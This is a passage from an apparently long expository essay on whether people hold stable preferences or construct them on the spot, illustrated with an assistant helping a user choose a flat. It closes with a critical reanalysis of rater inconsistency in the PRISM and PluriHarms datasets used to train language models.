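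The size of the effect matters less when judging what consistency can prove. Ariely and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker's old argument that shoppers who picked at random from whatever they could afford would still, as a group, buy less of a good when its price rose. So theories other than stable preferences also predict orderly demand. Similarly, someone who remembered all her past choices and never contradicted them would pass every test of consistency, no matter how she had made the first one.

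### How a choice can strengthen itself

Repeating an earlier answer saves effort, and changing it can look foolish. Choosing something may also make people like it more. In a common experiment, people rate several objects, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Their rating of the chosen object tends to rise, and their rating of the rejected one tends to fall.

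Chen and Risen raised a statistical objection to this design. Suppose someone's real liking for a lamp is 7 out of 10 and her liking for a vase is 5, but her ratings vary and she happens to give both a 6. If she has to choose one, she will probably take the lamp, because she likes it more. When she rates them again, her most likely ratings are 7 and 5. The gap has grown by two points, though her tastes have not changed. The choice revealed a preference that the first ratings had missed. To show that choosing changes what people like, researchers need to compare people who choose after the first set of ratings with people who choose after both sets.

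People sometimes even defend choices they never made. In experiments on what Johansson, Hall and colleagues call choice blindness, a participant picks the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly hands her the photograph she turned down. Many participants don't notice and explain why they chose it. Their explanations sound like reports of a preference, but they can't be describing the preference that led to the original choice. A user choosing between flats might notice such a swap, because the differences between flats are easier to remember than those between faces. She might be less likely to notice if an assistant wrongly summarised last month's conversation as "you care most about space". If she accepts the summary and gives reasons for it, the assistant will have two consistent answers, one of which it supplied.

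### Preferences that went back to where they were

If every choice permanently changed what people wanted, an assistant would soon have no original preferences left to find. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) tested how long such changes last. They asked 28 students to rate features of possible jobs, such as a private office or a 35-minute commute, from −5 to +5. The students then chose between two imaginary offers, one with higher pay and more holiday and the other with a shorter commute and a private office. They rated the features again right after choosing and once more a week later, by which time both companies had supposedly moved out of state.

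A second experiment, with 82 students, used the same offers and added another pair, with the final ratings no more than about 15 minutes after the choice. The figures below show how far the students' ratings leaned, on average, towards the job that they chose:

| | Before the offers | Just after choosing | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, one week | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Second experiment, same offers | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
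| Second experiment, new offers | 0.84 | 1.56 | 1.01 |

Before they had seen either offer, the students already leaned towards the job they would choose. Deciding roughly doubled that lean or more, which made a close call feel clearer, but it did not reverse anyone's general preferences. The increase was gone after a week, and with the new pair of offers it had largely gone within 10 minutes.

The middle row is an exception. Students who chose the shorter commute and private office had returned close to their earlier ratings, but those who chose the better-paid job had not, and Simon and colleagues have no clear explanation. In the first experiment, students also separately rated how much each feature mattered. The importance they gave to features that counted against their choice fell from 5.7 to 4.6 out of 8, and had recovered only to 4.8 a week later.

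Chen and Risen's objection is weaker here. All the students faced the same offers, so nobody had selected pairs that a student happened to have rated equally. If the second ratings had only measured more accurately what the students had wanted all along, the third should have stayed near them. A passing mood is harder to rule out, since a student who was briefly keen on short commutes might have both chosen the nearby job and rated commuting as important. Either way, the ratings later went back, which is good evidence that the students had fairly stable likes and dislikes before the question and kept them afterwards.

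This seems to conflict with the noise experiments, where the first figure still mattered after nine trials. But those sessions lasted about 25 minutes and asked for a price for the same noise repeatedly, so each answer was an obvious guide to the next. In the job experiments, the researchers removed the offers and asked about features one at a time again. An early answer may last as long as people still have reason to consult it. Simon and colleagues expect changes to last longer when someone keeps returning to a decision, as a driver who regrets buying a car might do at every petrol station. They also think that novel choices may teach people something lasting, and the students in their experiments had nothing at stake. The experiments are therefore closer to the situation of a user still browsing flats than to that of one who has signed a lease and moved in.

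### What the assistant learns when she repeats herself

Suppose one opening question leads the user to settle on 1.1 minutes of extra travel per additional square metre, and another would have led her to 1.4. Both rates are within the range her tastes allow. At 1.1, flat B's extra space is worth 22 minutes to her, less than the 25 minutes it adds to her journey, so she takes A. At 1.4, the space is worth 28 minutes, so she takes B. A month later the assistant finds a third flat, with 30 more square metres than A and a journey 35 minutes longer. At 1.1 she would accept up to 33 extra minutes, so she says no. At 1.4 she would accept up to 42, so she says yes. Whichever question came first, the assistant sees two answers that fit a single rate, and it doesn't see how she would have answered had it started with the other question.

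Her consistency still helps the assistant predict what she will say next, and it suggests that she is not answering at random. It can also show how she ranks things, as with the two wines. But it is strong evidence that she had a rate before the first conversation only if she would have been unlikely to repeat herself without one.

Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that she brought a settled preference for B to their first conversation and that she formed one during it. If she brought it, she has a 95% chance of choosing B again. If she formed it then, and the assistant opens by reminding her what she said, the chance might be 90%. Repeating her choice then raises the probability that she brought a settled preference from 50% to only 95 / (95 + 90), or 51%. Now suppose the assistant waits a week, leaves out the reminder, and starts from the train journey instead of the living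 room. If a preference she formed in the first conversation now gives her only a 50% chance of choosing B again, the same answer raises the probability to 95 / (95 + 50), or 66%. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why ten repetitions with the first answer still on the screen may be weaker evidence of a settled preference than one repetition without it.

If she chooses A this time, she may have learnt something during the week, or her tastes may not settle the choice. The assistant could then try flats that differ more. If she accepts 30 extra square metres for 20 more minutes of travel and refuses them for 50, however the assistant begins, her rate lies between two-thirds of a minute and one and two-thirds minutes per square metre. That range is too wide to decide between A and B, but it rules out many other flats.

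## What people bring to a choice and how the occasion acts on it

If the user accepts some trades and refuses others no matter how the assistant begins, she must have brought something to the conversation, even though what she brought doesn't settle whether she takes flat A or flat B. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade asked in 1999, "if people do not have economic preferences, what do they have instead?" Researchers who agree that people often construct their preferences still disagree about the answer.

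### A pillow he didn't know he wanted

Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher at Stanford, had helped to show that context changes people's choices. In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* (2007), he argued that his field had drawn far too sweeping conclusions. He had been content with the way he slept, but he took a surprising liking to the pillow in the title. He saw this as a sign of an inherent preference, his term for a stable disposition to like or dislike something. *The Synthesis of Preference* (Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, 2008) quotes his definition that such dispositions "reside within a person over an extended period, even before being tested". They can lie dormant for years, and a person can even be receptive to a kind of product that nobody has made yet.

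Simonson accepts that context often influences choices. But he thinks much of the evidence reflects people's difficulty in judging absolute amounts and trade-offs, which leads them to rely on whatever comparison is available. A user who is told only that a flat has 65 square metres may not know whether that is a lot. It will look big to her next to a flat with 45 and small next to one with 90, even if she has wanted a roomy flat all along. The survey about causes of death fits this account well, because only the dollar figures depended on the standard that people saw.

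He also objects that some key demonstrations used unusual tasks and may have benefited from the effects they were meant to demonstrate. One study, for example, asked people what they would charge to hear a scream through headphones, a decision few people ever face. Researchers looking for reversals also have good reason to use nearly balanced options, as Slovic and Lichtenstein did with two bets worth nine chips each. Their results show that people easily reverse close rankings, but not how many rankings in ordinary life are close.

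Kivetz and colleagues agree that laboratory experiments may overstate how much people construct their preferences, and they want more field experiments and studies of customer records. But they don't expect the effects to disappear outside the laboratory. They cite an earlier study of Economist.com, by Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan, as evidence that preference construction plays a major role in real decisions.

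According to Simonson, inherent preferences have the most influence when people experience a thing, because reference points are then less prominent. By her tenth week in flat B, the user has probably stopped comparing it with flat A and is reacting to the 50-minute train ride itself, or to having friends asleep in the living room. The assistant has to ask its questions before she has lived there. If Simonson is right, her inherent preferences have the least influence on her answers at that point.

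The noise experiments only partly support him. The anchor barely changed how participants ranked the noise among everyday annoyances, but it affected their prices even after they had heard the noise.

### Dispositions

Bettman, Luce and Payne, who did much of the research Simonson criticised, replied in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008). They argue that theories of construction already allow for stable preferences. This seems right, since someone who works out 17 × 24 from scratch every morning will keep getting 408. They also argue that construction can affect both how much people expect to enjoy something and how much they do enjoy it. If the assistant praised the quiet street outside flat B, the user may notice the quiet once she lives there and enjoy it more. Her experience would then be a less neutral test of the preferences she brought to the choice than Simonson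 suggests.

They also object that the notion of an "inherent" preference is unclear, and they would rather study the conditions that make preferences stable. In the pillow example, Simonson may have had a dormant liking for that sort of pillow, or something in the shop may have made it attractive without his noticing. Kivetz and colleagues, who are sympathetic to him, raise both possibilities and concede that it is currently hard to test which one explains a particular choice. If researchers infer an inherent preference only after somebody turns out to like something, they can explain any result that way.

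Kivetz and colleagues propose a middle position, in which people have stable dispositions towards general qualities, or "meta-attributes", such as pleasure, comfort and speed. These dispositions may come from genes, early childhood, needs, goals or values, and people need not be aware of them. People form a specific preference from these dispositions when they encounter a particular product. Someone may always have wanted a faster computer but only work out which processor speed or number of cores she wants when she has to buy one. A child who has never eaten chocolate may already have a disposition towards sweet food, and prefers chocolate to broccoli once she has tasted both.

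Simonson used the example of the Nintendo Wii, a games console with a remote that responds to the player's movements. It would be odd to claim that people had a preference for this remote before they had come across one. Kivetz and colleagues suggest that people had a disposition towards lifelike games, which the remote happened to satisfy.

This makes the idea easier to test. Researchers could measure how much children like sweet things, predict which of them will like chocolate most, and then let them taste it. That prediction could fail, whereas nobody can check in advance whether someone has a dormant preference for one pillow. In the flats example, the assistant could ask the user how often she has friends to stay and how she feels after a long train journey before showing her any flats. If her answers predict her choices across many different openings, they reflect something she brought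 with her.

But an assistant should not always aim at a disposition. The user may be disposed to choose B after seeing photographs and A after seeing a map, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. The assistant could use this stable fact about her to influence her choice, but not to learn which flat she wants. Kivetz and colleagues themselves say that people may differ in their disposition to construct preferences. So an inherent preference has to be a disposition to favour the same thing on different occasions, which is why they call inherent preferences independent of context.

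They also warn that a preference can look stable because a person keeps constructing it in the same context, as the user might if the assistant always showed photographs first.

### Working from basic values to a particular flat

In a 1991 article on eliciting values, Fischhoff described a range of views about how much people have worked out before they are asked a question. At one end, people have articulated values and already know what they think about any question a researcher might ask. At the other end, they have only basic values and must derive everything else from them. The first view is most plausible for simple, familiar questions, and the second for complex, unfamiliar ones.

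The same person can have a settled preference about one thing and not about another during one conversation. A user who has lived beside a railway line for ten years may know exactly how much noise she can stand. If she has never had a spare room, she has to work out what one would be worth to her from what she cares about in general. The assistant can simply ask her about the noise. If it asks about the spare room in the same way, she will probably answer just as quickly, but she may have made up her answer on the spot.

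Fischhoff (2005), in *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods*, breaks an evaluation into four parts. Somebody has to specify the question, and the person answering has to understand its terms, derive a value for that question from her more general basic values, and express that value publicly. Any of these can go wrong with the flats. The assistant may specify the question incompletely by asking "Would you travel further for more space?" without saying how much further or how much space. The user may think that 50 minutes covers only the train ride, when it is the door-to-door time. She may also struggle to express her view as a sum of money.

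A careful assistant can reduce these problems by asking better questions, but no wording can help the person derive an answer that her basic values don't settle.

*Knowing What You Want* describes three ways a procedure can distort the answers of people who aren't sure what they want. The procedure can add random error by confusing them, push them in one direction by hinting at the correct response, or make their judgments too extreme by suggesting that their opinions are clearer and more coherent than they are. An assistant could easily miss this last distortion. If it asks whether the commute or the space matters more and the user says space, her short, fluent answer may lead the assistant to treat a slight leaning, or none at all, as a firm priority.

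### How a third flat changes the choice

In the standard theory of choice, each option has a fixed value and people pick the option with the highest one. Adding a third flat to a choice between flats A and B could therefore draw people away from B, but it could never lead someone who preferred A to take B instead. Simonson and Tversky reported in 1992 that, under certain conditions, adding a brand to the set raises the share of one already in it. They used "context" to mean only the set of options, and noted that other researchers include other features of the choice environment as well.

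A common way to get this result is to add a decoy. Suppose the assistant also shows the user a 50-square-metre flat 80 minutes from her office. It is smaller and further away than B, and slightly bigger but much further away than A. Nobody is likely to choose it, but it makes B look good because B clearly beats it, and some people switch from A to B. This is called the attraction effect.

Kivetz and colleagues point out that the effect depends on what people already want. The decoy makes B look better only to someone who already wants more space and a shorter journey. Someone who cared about neither would not see the decoy as worse than B. Similarly, loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, requires people to already see one change as a loss and the other as a gain.

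This holds even in a model where comparisons do all the work. In *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019), an option has no overall value of its own. Its value is the sum of its results against each of the other options on each feature:

V(x; X) = Σ xₙ / (xₙ + yₙ), summed over every feature n and every other option y in the set X

Here xₙ is the score of option x on feature n, and yₙ is the score of the option it is up against. Suppose the user scores flat A at 5 for space and 10 for closeness to work, flat B at 8 and 6, and the decoy at 6 and 1. With only A and B on offer, A gets 5/13 for space and 10/16 for closeness, or 1.01 in total, and B gets 8/13 + 6/16 = 0.99. Adding the decoy changes which flat comes first:

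| | A and B only | With the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 1.01 | 2.37 |
| Flat B | 0.99 | 2.42 |
| Decoy | – | 1.21 |

The decoy puts B ahead of A, but no set of flats could put the decoy ahead of B. B scores higher on both space and closeness, so it beats the decoy directly and does better than the decoy against every other flat. The scores come from the user and stay the same whichever flats the assistant shows her.

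In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when it is in the middle of the range. Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan modelled this by assuming that each extra unit of a quality adds less value than the one before. Suppose a user scores three flats on how far each beats the worst on offer for space and for closeness. The first gets 0 and 4 points, the second 2 and 2, and the third 4 and 0. Simple addition gives each flat 4 points. If she takes the square root of each score before adding, the totals are 2, 2.8 and 2, and the middle flat wins. Her values still influence the result, because they determine how much extra space or closeness earns a point.

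Another explanation is that people have a good reason to choose the middle option. *Extending Compromise Effect Models* describes a theory that consumers are unsure how much of a quality they want, but surer how their tastes compare with other people's, and that they treat the range on offer as a clue to what other people want. The user may not know how many square metres she needs, but know that she likes space about as much as most renters do. If the assistant shows her flats with 45, 55 and 65 square metres, choosing 55 is a sensible guess. If it shows her flats with 55, 65 and 75, she will choose 65 for the same reason. Her taste relative to other renters is the same both times, but the flat she picks depends on which flats the assistant shows her.

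*Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* cites several failed attempts to replicate context effects, including the attraction effect, and proposes a theory of when context will not reverse preferences. Even if the effects were large and reliable, Kivetz and colleagues would have shown only that people know whether more or less of a feature is better, not that they have a rate for trading one feature for another.

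### How far the occasion can move her

Tversky and Simonson put the two influences into one formula in *Context-Dependent Preferences* (1993). Kivetz and colleagues write it like this:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ × g(x, S)

Here x is an option, such as flat A, and S is the set of options on offer. v(x) is x's value to the person whatever else is on offer, g(x, S) is what x gains or loses because of the other options in S, and θ is the weight given to that gain or loss. V(x, S) is the total, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. If θ is zero, the other options make no difference and the formula becomes the standard theory.

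Kivetz and colleagues treat v(x) as the inherent part of a preference and the rest as the constructed part. They expect θ to differ between people, products and situations. In the original model, S is only a set of options. Letting S stand for the whole occasion, including the assistant's opening question, goes beyond that model but doesn't change the arithmetic.

Suppose v(A) is 6 and v(B) is 5. Flat C has 40 square metres and is 70 minutes away, so it is smaller and further from work than either of them, and v(C) is 1. Suppose also that no context can shift the gap between two flats by more than 2:

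| | Gap in v | Gap in V, depending on the context | Can the context reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −1 to 3 | Yes |
| A over C | 5 | 3 to 7 | No |
| B over C | 4 | 2 to 6 | No |

If the assistant opens with the map, the user may prefer A by as much as 3 points, and if it opens with the photographs, she may prefer B by 1. But nothing it says can lift C above either of the others. She may never have thought about any of these flats and may construct all three pairwise rankings during the conversation, but what she brought to it had already determined that A and B would both rank above C.

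People may therefore construct only some of their rankings on the occasion, with others settled before anyone asks. A context could reverse a ranking only if the gap in v between the options was smaller than the largest shift the context could cause. Whether people have preferences for an assistant to discover would then depend on which options they were comparing.

The numbers are invented, and the formula sets no limit on the occasion's effect. But there is some evidence of a limit when one option is plainly better. Almost all the MIT students valued the rare wine above the ordinary one, whatever their social security digits. Rankings that involve a trade-off, such as the one between the two road safety programmes, seem much less secure. To know how many of a person's rankings are settled, researchers would need to know how consistently she gives the same answers and whether they can estimate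 v separately from the occasion's effect.

The stable part can also change. Kivetz and colleagues compare it to the climate, which changes slowly while the weather varies from day to day, and add that a passing influence may affect how the stable part develops. If the photographs lead the user to take flat B, she may care more about space after three years there than she did when she moved in. Most of the changes in the job experiments faded within a week, but those students never worked in the job they chose.

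Small shifts can also add up when v stays the same. Suppose there is a fourth flat, D, which is close to work but on a noisy road, and v(D) is 3.5. A context could put D above B, which is 1.5 points higher, but not above A, which is 2.5 points higher. In one conversation, the assistant's photographs lead the user to prefer B to A, and she crosses A off her list. In the next, the assistant compares only B and D, starting with the noise of B's neighbours, and she chooses D. Each change was within the limit of 2 points, but she has ended up with a flat she would not have chosen over A in any context. The assistant could catch this by asking her to compare D with A before she signs the lease.

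## How much of an answer repeats when people are asked again

Asking people the same question again helps to show how much of an answer could come from a settled preference. Suppose a researcher asks a hundred renters how many extra minutes they would travel to have a spare room, then asks them again six months later. Matching answers wouldn't prove that the renters had a limit in mind before the first question, because people can repeat a figure they made up on the spot. But if the second answers are unrelated to the first, an assistant that recorded the first ones has learnt nothing it can use.

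### What a retest correlation measures

Researchers usually compare the two rounds with a test-retest correlation. It is 1 if everyone keeps exactly the same position relative to the others, and 0 if the first answers are no help in predicting the second. A simple model treats each answer as the sum of a lasting part, which is the same both times, and a passing part, which varies at random from one occasion to the next. Then:

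r = variance of the lasting part / (variance of the lasting part + variance of the passing part)

Here r is the correlation, and variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose the renters' lasting limits have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and passing influences, such as a bad journey that morning, shift their answers with a standard deviation of 10 minutes too. Each variance is 100, so r is 100 / (100 + 100), or 0.5, and half of the variance in the answers comes from lasting differences between renters.

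The correlation r describes the group and can mislead us about individuals. If the renters' limits were more similar, with a standard deviation of only 5 minutes, r would fall to 25 / (25 + 100), or 0.2, even though each renter was as consistent as before. If a rail strike between the two occasions took ten minutes off everyone's limit, r would stay the same even though every renter had changed her answer. The lasting part also includes the effect of anything else the two occasions share, such as the wording of the question.

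### Questionnaires and gambles

People's answers to questionnaires about risk are more stable than their choices between gambles for real money, although many economists prefer the gambles. They distrust the questionnaires because people can easily claim to be daring when no money is at stake.

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk-taking. Six months later, 109 of them took the measures again:

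| Kind of measure | Example | Average retest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | "How likely would you be to go white-water rafting?" | 0.68 |
| Reports of actual habits | Cigarettes smoked per day | 0.65 |
| Behavioural tasks | Choosing between lotteries | 0.46 |

Because so few people took the retest, the figure for behavioural tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.63. Even so, roughly half the variation in how people behaved in these tasks seems not to have lasted six months.

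Frey and colleagues suggest that people recall the same typical episodes from their lives each time they fill in a questionnaire. The behavioural tasks differ widely in format and instructions, so each one may lead people to construct a different preference. This would explain why a person's results differ between tasks, but it explains less well why someone behaves differently in the same task six months later.

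On average, the tasks correlated at only 0.08 with each other and 0.06 with the questionnaires. Some of this disagreement is noise, because two unreliable measures can't correlate strongly even if they measure the same thing. The highest correlation we can expect is the square root of the product of their retest correlations, which for a typical questionnaire and a typical task is √(0.68 × 0.46), or 0.56. The actual correlation of 0.06 is far lower, and the gap between tasks and questionnaires remained when Frey and colleagues corrected for unreliability. Bagaini et al. (2025) likewise note that past work has found disagreement between measures of risk preference, and that only some of them are reliable.

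People's descriptions of themselves seem to reflect something that others can also see. Frey and colleagues use this to answer the objection that questionnaires measure a stable self-image rather than a stable preference. They cite a meta-analysis of research on impulsivity, a related trait, in which self-reports correlated at about 0.5 with reports from people who knew the participants, while behavioural tasks correlated with those reports at only about 0.1.

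Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor, a score for what the various measures have in common, and its retest correlation was 0.85. This factor reflected the questionnaires and the reported habits but hardly reflected the behavioural tasks at all. A separate factor that combined several lottery tasks was not much more stable than the tasks themselves. Combining measures can therefore reveal a stable disposition, but only if the measures reflect the same one.

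If an assistant asks a user whether she generally takes risks, she will probably give a more repeatable answer than if it offers her a hypothetical gamble. But her answer will also be less specific, and the assistant won't be able to tell from it whether she would take the P bet or the $ bet at the Four Queens.

### Opinions that may not exist

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several issues people's answers in one survey hardly predicted their answers in a later one. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and had answered anyway. Such answers became known as non-attitudes. According to the survey research that Ghafouri and colleagues review, people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and results change dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

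Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder challenged this conclusion in 2008. They found that the average of each person's answers to many questions about an issue was much more stable than the separate answers. Part of the instability Converse had seen was therefore measurement error. Someone may have a real view about government spending but misread one question about it, or find that none of the options quite fits.

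The standard formula for the effect of averaging shows how large it can be. If each question has a retest correlation of r, and the questions share the same lasting part but have unrelated errors, the average of k questions has a retest correlation of:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Ten questions that each have a correlation of only 0.4 give an average with a correlation of 4 / 4.6, or 0.87. If everybody answered at random, the correlation would be zero however many questions the researchers averaged. So people can't all have been making up their answers from nothing.

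Some people could still have been answering at random. Suppose 40% of people have firm opinions that they express in every answer, and the other 60% answer at random. If the answers in both groups are equally spread out around the same average, each question will again have a retest correlation of 0.4. Averaging each person's answers to ten questions makes the random answers largely cancel out, and the correlation rises to 0.87, just as it does when everyone has a real opinion and expresses it badly. The rise alone doesn't distinguish these two populations, so we would need to look at individuals. In the mixed population, some people would take the same side nearly every time, while the rest would split their answers about evenly.

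Averaging also changes what researchers are measuring. The average of twenty answers about government spending shows which way someone leans on spending in general, but she may still have no view on a particular subsidy. The political scientist John Zaller thought that people hold many considerations about an issue and base each answer on whichever ones come to mind. On his account, a person's average can be stable because it reflects the whole collection of considerations.

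Shalom Schwartz's surveys of basic values also combine several questions for each value, so a person's score for security can be stable even if their answers to the separate questions about it are fairly inconsistent. Similarly, the user's answers to twenty questions could together show a stable preference for space, and she could still change her mind about flats A and B from one week to the next.

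### How well people predict themselves

Researchers who build AI simulations of particular people need to know how often those people would give the same answers if asked again. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a revision of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI system interviewed each participant aloud for about two hours. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test and played games for money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, test and games.

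The researchers asked a language model to answer as each person would, giving it different amounts of information about her. They also trained a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions. On 150 survey questions, the predictions matched people's first answers this often:

| Source of the prediction | Same answer |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
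| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model trained on other people's answers | 75.2% |
| The person herself, two weeks later | 79.5% |

People gave a different answer about one time in five after two weeks. The questions included facts about their lives that should rarely change in that time, such as whether they had a supervisor at work, so their opinions may have been less stable than their answers overall. Since 59.3% of people gave the most popular answer, some of the agreement between the two rounds must come from questions that most people answer the same way.

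Choices in the games were harder to predict. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's second choices differed from their first by 0.21 on average. Guessing the group's average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, so using a person's own choice from two weeks earlier reduced the error by only a quarter. Park and colleagues also report a retest correlation of 0.90 for the games, so how stable people appear depends heavily on the measure.

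It is tempting to treat 79.5% as the highest accuracy that any prediction could reach. By that standard, the simulation that used interviews and surveys got about 92% of the way there. A person's inconsistency does limit how well anyone can predict her, but the limit isn't exactly 79.5%. Suppose she answers yes to a yes-or-no question with probability p each time, where p is at least a half, and her answers on different days are independent. Then:

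- two of her answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)²
- someone who knows her leaning, and so always guesses yes, is right with probability p

If p is 0.884 on every question, her answers match 79.5% of the time, but the guesser is right 88.4% of the time. The guesser does better because the guess is always her more likely answer, while either of her two answers can differ from it. Suppose instead that she has a fixed answer to 59% of the questions and picks at random between two answers on the other 41%. Her answers still match 79.5% of the time, but someone who knows only her lasting leanings can't be right more often than that.

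These two people need different kinds of help. An assistant could ask the first one the same questions on several days and learn which way she leans on each. Doing this with the second would waste her time on 41% of the questions, because she doesn't lean either way on them. The assistant couldn't tell the two apart from a single retest, which gives the same figure for both.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building simulations of individuals, reports a slightly higher figure for how well people reproduce their answers, with retest accuracy averaging 81.7% across 17 tasks. According to *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), the 2,058 American participants answered questions in four waves, the last of which repeated a pricing study and 16 classic experiments on heuristics and biases from the earlier waves.

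However, this accuracy score gives partial credit when two answers are close. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which uses the same kind of score to compare people from this dataset with their simulated twins, counts a 5 and a 6 on a seven-point scale as 83.3% accurate. Two answers picked at random from such a scale would score about 62% on average by the same method. So the 81.7% here isn't the share of answers that people repeated exactly, and it isn't comparable with the 79.5% in Park and colleagues' survey.

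### Rating the same reply twice

The raters whose judgments are used to train language models may be less consistent than this. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for raters who had judged the same or nearly the same thing more than once.

The first dataset, PRISM, comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people talked to 21 language models about subjects they chose, some of them controversial. Participants rated each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100.

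Ghafouri and colleagues found similar items using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 meaning identical. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same request twice. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if one person's scores differed by 15 points or more. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

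They then took the 44 inconsistent pairs from PRISM in which the message, the reply and the model were all identical, and classified each one:

| Classification | Pairs | Share | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% | 36.5 points |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% | 33.1 points |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | 9% | 31.0 points |
| Genuine but not yet settled | 1 | 2% | 22.0 points |

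One rater said "Hello", received the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored that reply 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues called these ratings non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would produce them. Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to a reply that declined to say whether Kanye West was a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind. They called other cases artefacts, including one in which the model merely repeated the user's message and the rater scored the reply 47 one time and 1 the other.

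PluriHarms had even larger swings. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency affects the labels that developers would use. When they kept only the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. That half also rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half.

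### How much of this is inconsistency

Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the differences between a rater's scores, and they treat a gap that large as more than ordinary noise. But if the differences followed a normal distribution around zero, about 32% of them would be larger than one standard deviation. Ordinary noise could therefore produce roughly as many inconsistent pairs as they found, so the percentages alone aren't evidence of anything else. Noise of this size still matters, because 15 points can easily change which of two replies a rater seems to prefer.

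Many of the pairs also weren't repeats, since only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical replies. In most of the others, the rater had sent the same message but received a different reply, and we would expect someone with a preference between the two replies to score them differently.

An appendix gives a much higher rate for PRISM, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, but doesn't explain how the pool grew from 683. Each opening message in the dataset drew up to four replies from different models, which make six pairs, so the 8,011 conversations could supply up to 48,066 pairs of different replies to the same message. The larger pool may consist mostly of such pairs, in which case its rate is weak evidence of inconsistency. The same doubt applies to the claim that a typical PRISM rater contradicted herself on 56.4% of similar pairs, a figure close to the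 larger pool's rate.

The 57% and 32% are shares of 44 pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues selected for being inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. The researchers left out everyone who rated an identical reply the same way twice, and acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are overall.

Some of the 44 may not be repeats over time. After the opening turn in PRISM, participants rated two replies from the same model to each message, and a model can easily produce the same words twice. One of the 44 proposed moving on from a discussion of slavery, and a participant would be unlikely to receive that reply word for word in two separate conversations. If she saw two copies at once, each with its own slider, she may have rated them differently because the task seemed to call for a difference. That would be a poor rating, but it would not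 show that her opinion had changed. Kirk and colleagues warn that a sliding scale is demanding and adds some noise to each person's ratings.

The PluriHarms figure of 35.7% has a similar problem, because it comes from seven pairs of requests, and the researchers judged that four of those pairs differed in ways that ought to affect the ratings. The other three asked for the same thing in different words:

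| Request | Scores within 15 points | Scores more than 30 points apart | Average scores for the two wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 89.0% | 5.0% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 63.3% | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding reactor safety controls | 58.2% | 17.6% fell between 15 and 30; 24.2% were further apart | 79.6 and 64.7 |

Across the three requests, 70.8% of people's paired scores were within 15 points of each other, and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. People were most consistent on the request that almost nobody would find harmful. On the security question, many people scored the two wordings very differently, but the averages were nearly the same, so a developer who averaged over enough raters would get about the same result from either wording. The second wording of the reactor request lowered the average score by 15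 points, and adding more raters would not remove that shift. This is the study's best evidence that wording can shift a whole group's scores in one direction, but it depends on one researcher's judgment that the two reactor requests were equivalent.

The 18.6% of flipped labels comes from a different measure. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted requests into themes, such as privacy, and divided how much each rater's scores varied within a theme by how much they varied within random groups of requests. This measure never compares two ratings of the same request. Suppose a rater gives 5 to a question about which degrees bank executives hold and 80 to a request for schoolchildren's personal details. If both come under privacy, her scores vary widely within the theme and she looks inconsistent, although she has drawn a sensible distinction. Filtering out raters like her could make the labels worse.

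The flips could also partly be due to chance. The researchers drew five raters at a time and took the majority verdict, which can easily change with a different five. Using only the consistent raters flipped 17 labels, and using only the inconsistent ones flipped 11. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many flips to expect from a filter unrelated to consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

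### Noise or carelessness

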